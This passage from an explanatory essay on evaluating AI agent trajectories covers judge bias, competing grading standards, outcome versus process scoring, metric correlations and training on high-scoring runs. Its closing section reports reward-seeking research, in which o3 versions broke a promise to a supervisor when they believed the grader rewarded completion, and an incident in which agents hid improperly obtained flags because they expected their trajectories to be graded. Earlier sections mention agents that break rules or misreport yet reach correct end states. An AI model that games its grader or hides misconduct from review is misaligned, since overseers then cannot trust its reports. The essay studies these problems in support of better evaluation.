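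Family preference can also decide which agents pass an absolute threshold. Suppose a company releases any agent that scores at least 4.5 out of 7, and its judge adds 0.75 points for agents from its own family. An agent from that family that deserves a 4 gets 4.75 and passes, while an equally good agent from another developer fails. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with the help of a judge from another family. The company would also need to adjust the pass mark for that judge's general strictness, or it could reject agents that deserve to pass.

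When a model reviews its own actions, there may be no other agent to compare with and no second judge to disagree, and the verdict can decide whether a harmful action goes ahead. A fresh context removes the cue that the action is the model's own, but the reviewer still has the same gaps in knowledge as the agent. A reviewer from another model family may detect different mistakes.

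## Competing standards for a good trajectory

Even an unbiased judge needs a standard. Developers use at least seven, and the choice of standard changes the verdict on the faulty refund run, in which the agent skipped the eligibility check but refunded a customer who was eligible.

| Standard | Question for the grader | Verdict on the faulty refund |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Did the agent follow the procedure? | Fail |
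| Harm and side effects | Did anyone lose money, data or privacy? | Pass |
| Economy | Did the agent waste steps? | Pass, with one step fewer than the correct run |
| Sound reasoning | Did the agent have grounds for each action? | Fail |
| Honest reporting | Does the reply match what happened? | Pass, unless the agent claims to have checked |
| Likeness to known solutions | Does the run resemble runs that worked? | Partial credit |
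| User's experience | Did the customer get good service? | Pass |

Most evaluations combine several of these standards. Cao and colleagues, for example, score whether the agent finished the task, what the run cost, how well the agent served the user, and whether it followed the policy and kept to the facts.

Measures of a single standard, such as efficiency, can also conflict. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took more than two minutes per task, compared with under a minute for the other two agents, but it scored best for avoiding redundant tool calls (with GPT-5 as the judge). Whether it was efficient depends on whether the developer measures time or steps. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) considers the length of the run, invalid actions, repeated loops and how early the first error came.

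Sound reasoning is especially hard to grade because the written record may omit the reasoning that produced an action. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

### One run, two verdicts

Anthropic's January 2026 guide to agent evaluations describes a tau2-bench run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The agent found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better solution than the benchmark allowed for, and the benchmark scored the run as a failure.

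A grader would rate this run excellent for the user's experience but a failure for its likeness to the known solution. Whether the agent followed the rules depends on whether the grader applies the letter of the policy or its purpose. An airline might well prefer an agent that reports loopholes to one that uses them.

Anthropic presents the case as a sign that capable agents outgrow fixed tests. But tau2-bench mainly grades outcomes, so the run probably failed because of its result rather than the steps the agent took. Outcome checks, too, depend on someone's opinion of the right result.

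### The case for grading outcomes first

Anthropic nevertheless recommends that developers usually grade what the agent produced instead of the path it took. Its engineers found that tests requiring specific tool calls in a set order broke too easily, because agents regularly found valid routes that the test designers had not foreseen. This problem should get worse as agents improve, since a better agent can take more valid routes.

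Outcomes are also easier to check. A program can compare two databases with very little compute and get the same answer every time, whereas even trained people often disagree about whether a run followed a policy.

The strongest argument for grading outcomes alone is that a bad habit should eventually produce a bad outcome, since an agent that skips the eligibility check will at some point serve an ineligible customer. Anthropic advises developers to test cases where the agent should act as well as cases where it shouldn't. In such a test set, an agent that skips the check fails the cases with ineligible customers, so graders can detect the problem without reading a trajectory.

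That works only if the test set contains the right cases. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks. If 5% of customers are ineligible and a developer picks 20 ordinary requests at random, there is a 36% chance that none comes from an ineligible customer. The developer can deliberately add requests from ineligible customers, but a developer who has thought of that danger could also write a rule against it.

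Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent grades both the outcome and the steps the agent took. It checks that the refund went through and requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. The sample lists the required tool calls without prescribing an order, so an agent that verified the customer after issuing the refund might still pass.

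### Harms that leave the outcome intact

But an agent can break rules or make false statements and still leave the end state correct, as in the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found. It can also do harm just by reading data. If an agent opens a stranger's order before refunding the right one, it has breached the stranger's privacy, but the final database is the same as if it hadn't.

A broader outcome check can catch some of these harms. In Wu and colleagues' *ClawTrack*, the outcome grader inspects the services' logs as well as the finished work, and a severe violation, such as leaking private information, reduces the task score to zero. Whether an action counts as part of the outcome or only part of the path therefore depends partly on what the test environment records.

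Some faults don't appear even in a complete record of one run. Cao and colleagues mention agents that demand more identity checks from some groups of users than from others. Each conversation could look reasonable on its own, so a grader would have to compare many to find the pattern.

How much the path matters also depends on what the agent can undo. Sahoo and colleagues warn that agents that succeed by trial and error may behave unpredictably when tests are expensive or actions are irreversible. Blindly retrying a test suite forty times wastes some computing time, but doing the same with a bank transfer could empty an account.

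### Hard cases

Graders differ widely in how they score an error that the agent later corrects. Im's annotators agreed to ignore it if the final state was right. Sahoo and colleagues deduct points for backtracking. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for coding runs that gives credit when the agent changes its approach after an error.

A reasonable dividing line is whether the mistake affected anyone before the agent corrected it. Looking up the wrong order and then the right one takes a few extra seconds. Refunding the wrong order and then reclaiming the money restores the balances, but someone else had the money in the meantime.

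Exploration that finds nothing is harder to judge. In one of Wu and colleagues' runs, the agent got a perfect task score but only 0.38 for process, because it spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before it came across the answer. They distinguish such searching from legitimate exploration by whether the agent refined its strategy as it went. This test is fair, but the judge works from a rubric based on the correct solution. A grader who knows the answer can easily mistake a plausible dead end for an aimless one, such as when a programmer rules out two likely causes of a bug before finding the third.

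Li and colleagues tried to measure useful changes of direction by counting how often a change soon led to an edit or a narrower search. When they compared passing and failing runs on the same task, the measure ranked the passing run higher in only 20.2% of pairs, so they dropped it. This may be because an agent that keeps changing direction is usually struggling, even if some of the changes help.

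An agent can also make sound decisions and get a bad result. Kimi K2.6 came last on the coding leaderboard by Podivilov and colleagues, with 24 out of 100 for tool use. They traced most of its failures to malformed tool arguments, which they blame on a bug at OpenRouter, the service that connected them to the model. The low score is therefore a misleading measure of the model's ability. But 15 of the 21 reviews also mentioned that the agent kept sending nearly the same faulty call after error messages had named the missing fields. A grader who reads the trajectory can separate the agent's bad luck from its poor response to the errors.

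The last difficulty is that experts leave many rules unwritten. When there is no written policy, Cao and colleagues treat the agent's instructions as the rules. Those instructions may not mention that a support agent shouldn't browse other customers' orders, because a human employee would already know that.

Anthropic recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks. It cites tasks on Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, that asked for a script without naming the file path the tests expected. Enforcing an unwritten rule can be just as unfair to the agent, but a grader that ignores the rule will pass runs that an expert would reject. Adding the rule to the task description solves the problem only for future runs.

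### Whether separate scores measure separate things

A developer who can't choose between standards might grade trajectories by several and report all the scores. This helps only if the scores measure different things. Podivilov and colleagues calculated the correlations between their five judged metrics and programmed checks across 15 agents.

| | End result | Instructions | Pitfalls | Pleasantness | Tool use |
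|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.89 | | | | |
| Pitfalls | 0.90 | 0.93 | | | |
| Pleasantness | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.96 | | |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | |
| Programmed checks | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Agents' scores for pitfalls and pleasantness are almost perfectly correlated (0.96). This may be because good agents do well on every measure, or because the judge, GPT-5.4, gives scores in which its overall judgment of a run influences all five. The second explanation fits the fact that the programmed checks, which don't involve the judge, have the weakest correlations in the table.

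But the programmed checks are also less stable, which lowers their correlations with everything else. When Podivilov and colleagues ran one agent five times, it passed half of the 32 scenarios on some attempts and failed them on others. With only 15 agents, the true correlation between tool use and the programmed checks, estimated at 0.40, could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.76.

Podivilov and colleagues argue that the metrics carry mostly separate information. They divided each score by the agent's overall score to remove the effect of general ability, and the strong positive correlations disappeared. The lowest correlation was then −0.74, between the programmed checks and pleasantness.

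This is weaker evidence than it seems. After the division, each agent's six scores add up to the same total, so when one is higher, the others must be lower on average. Six scores with a fixed total and equal spread have an average correlation of −0.2, whatever they measure. The average in the published table is about −0.16.

Results for individual agents are better evidence that the scores can diverge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same overall score in Claude Code as in Explyt's harness. But in Claude Code it passed the programmed checks more often (90.6% of runs, compared with 81.2%) and scored lower for tool use (58, compared with 83).

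DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash also had similar totals, 64.1 and 64.8. Pro more often paused when told to and stayed within the permitted files, but Flash completed more of the work. The better choice depends on whether a developer cares more about rules or results.

A metric's name does not always describe what the judge scored. Podivilov and colleagues conclude from the written reviews that GPT-5.5 was better than Claude Opus 4.7 at following the form of a task, such as its message format and step boundaries. Yet Opus scored higher on instruction compliance, 75 to 70.

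Wu and colleagues calculated correlations across 13,641 individual runs instead of across agents' averages. Their four process criteria correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.67, and verification of results was the most distinct. These correlations should be lower than those between averages, because a score for one run is noisier than an average over many. The criteria overlap considerably, but they don't seem to measure exactly the same thing.

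### Testing a standard against later failures and expert opinion

One way to test whether a score is useful is to check whether it predicts failures; showing that it differs from another score is not enough. Li and colleagues tested a score based on seven measures that a program can compute from the record, such as whether the agent's actions match its stated intentions. They sorted 413,278 records of coding runs into ten equal groups by score, and the share that solved the task rose steadily from 54.1% in the lowest group to 86.9% in the highest.

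Part of this result was built in, because the team had kept only measures that tended to be higher for passing runs. It also relates scores only to the outcome of the same run. A low score for a passing run is supposed to indicate that the agent may fail next time, so testing this requires repeating the task. Podivilov and colleagues' five repetitions would suit this well, since 15 scenarios passed every time and 16 only sometimes. If process scores detect luck, passing runs should score lower in the second group, even after accounting for task difficulty.

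Scores can also be tested against expert judgment. Li and colleagues took passing runs on 300 tasks, formed 900 pairs with different scores, and had five software-engineering students choose the better run in each. They excluded 176 pairs because the verdict depended on which run was shown first. On the rest, the students agreed with the score 78.7% of the time. That is well above chance, but only one student judged each pair, so it is unknown how often two students would have agreed.

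The score can fail to reward an agent for testing its fix. In one of the disagreements, both agents made the same one-line fix. One reproduced the bug, ran the existing test and added more tests, while the other stopped without confirming that any test passed. Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the same pairs, preferred the first agent, but the second had the higher score.

### Training on high-scoring runs

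If a process score identifies good behaviour, models trained on high-scoring runs should become better agents. Li and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on different sets of 1,024 passing runs from a single teacher model, then tested each version on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Random passing runs | 24.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
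| Lowest process score | 21.8% |
| Highest process score | 27.6% |
| Highest score from a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

Training on the lowest-scoring runs made the model slightly worse, even though all of those runs had passed their tests. Selecting the shortest runs, which applies the economy standard alone, worked no better than selecting at random. The judge's selection worked best, but Li and colleagues estimate that judging the 38,382 eligible runs costs about $2,750, whereas their program can score the full collection of 258,134 for less than a dollar.

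These differences are small. The 2.8-point gain over random selection amounts to 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the team trained each version only once. When they dropped the agreement between intentions and actions from the score used for selection, the result fell to 23.0%, below random selection. Either that part of the score is essential or results vary a lot between training runs.

Wu and colleagues found larger gains. They collected about 20,000 runs and trained three Qwen3 models on 5,000 successful ones, chosen either at random or by process score. Choosing by process score instead of at random raised the average task score from 0.326 to 0.410 for the smallest model, from 0.479 to 0.569 for the middle one, and from 0.551 to 0.637 for the largest. Pass rates also rose, but *ClawTrack* requires a minimum process score for a pass, though not for the task score, so the gains in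 pass rate partly reflect the selection criterion.

However, the runs came from several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so selecting by process score may have favored runs from the best teacher model as well as runs with the best process. Some training runs and some test tasks also came from the same benchmark, WildClawBench.

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), agents learn to carry out the later stages of training other language models. Selecting their training runs by behaviour alone gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for selection by outcome alone. But selection by outcome improved results in eight of the 12 test settings, compared with seven for selection by behaviour, so the choice between them depends on whether a developer gives more weight to the overall score or to the number of settings improved.

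Process scores can also serve as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data-analysis agent trained this way reached 78.73% on the DABench benchmark and outperformed one trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent stopped improving after about 200 training steps, when its choices had become less varied.

An agent trained with only a process reward can score well on its trajectory but produce a poor result. *CanvasAgent* (2026) trains an agent to create and edit images with tools, using an outcome reward for the final image and a process reward. Training without the outcome reward raised the trajectory score from 0.849 to a high of 0.907, but lowered the score for how well the image matched the request from 0.869 to 0.320. Training without the process reward also lowered the match score, to 0.421.

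### Learning to please the scorer

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to aim for the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. Each copy then had to choose between completing a coding task and keeping a promise to its supervisor.

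| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. It was not simply less honest, since it kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues point out that, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model is indistinguishable from one that follows its developers' intentions.

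If an agent expects its trajectory to be graded, high process scores would be little evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody will read the trajectory. For example, the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident held back improperly obtained flags because they expected trajectory grading.

Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate selected runs rather than rewarding the models' own attempts, so this risk is probably smaller in their experiments. But imitation still passes on whatever the score overrates, so a model trained on runs like the one that skipped its tests could learn to skip tests too. A developer can check for this by testing the finished agent with a grader that uses a different standard and is reserved for that test.
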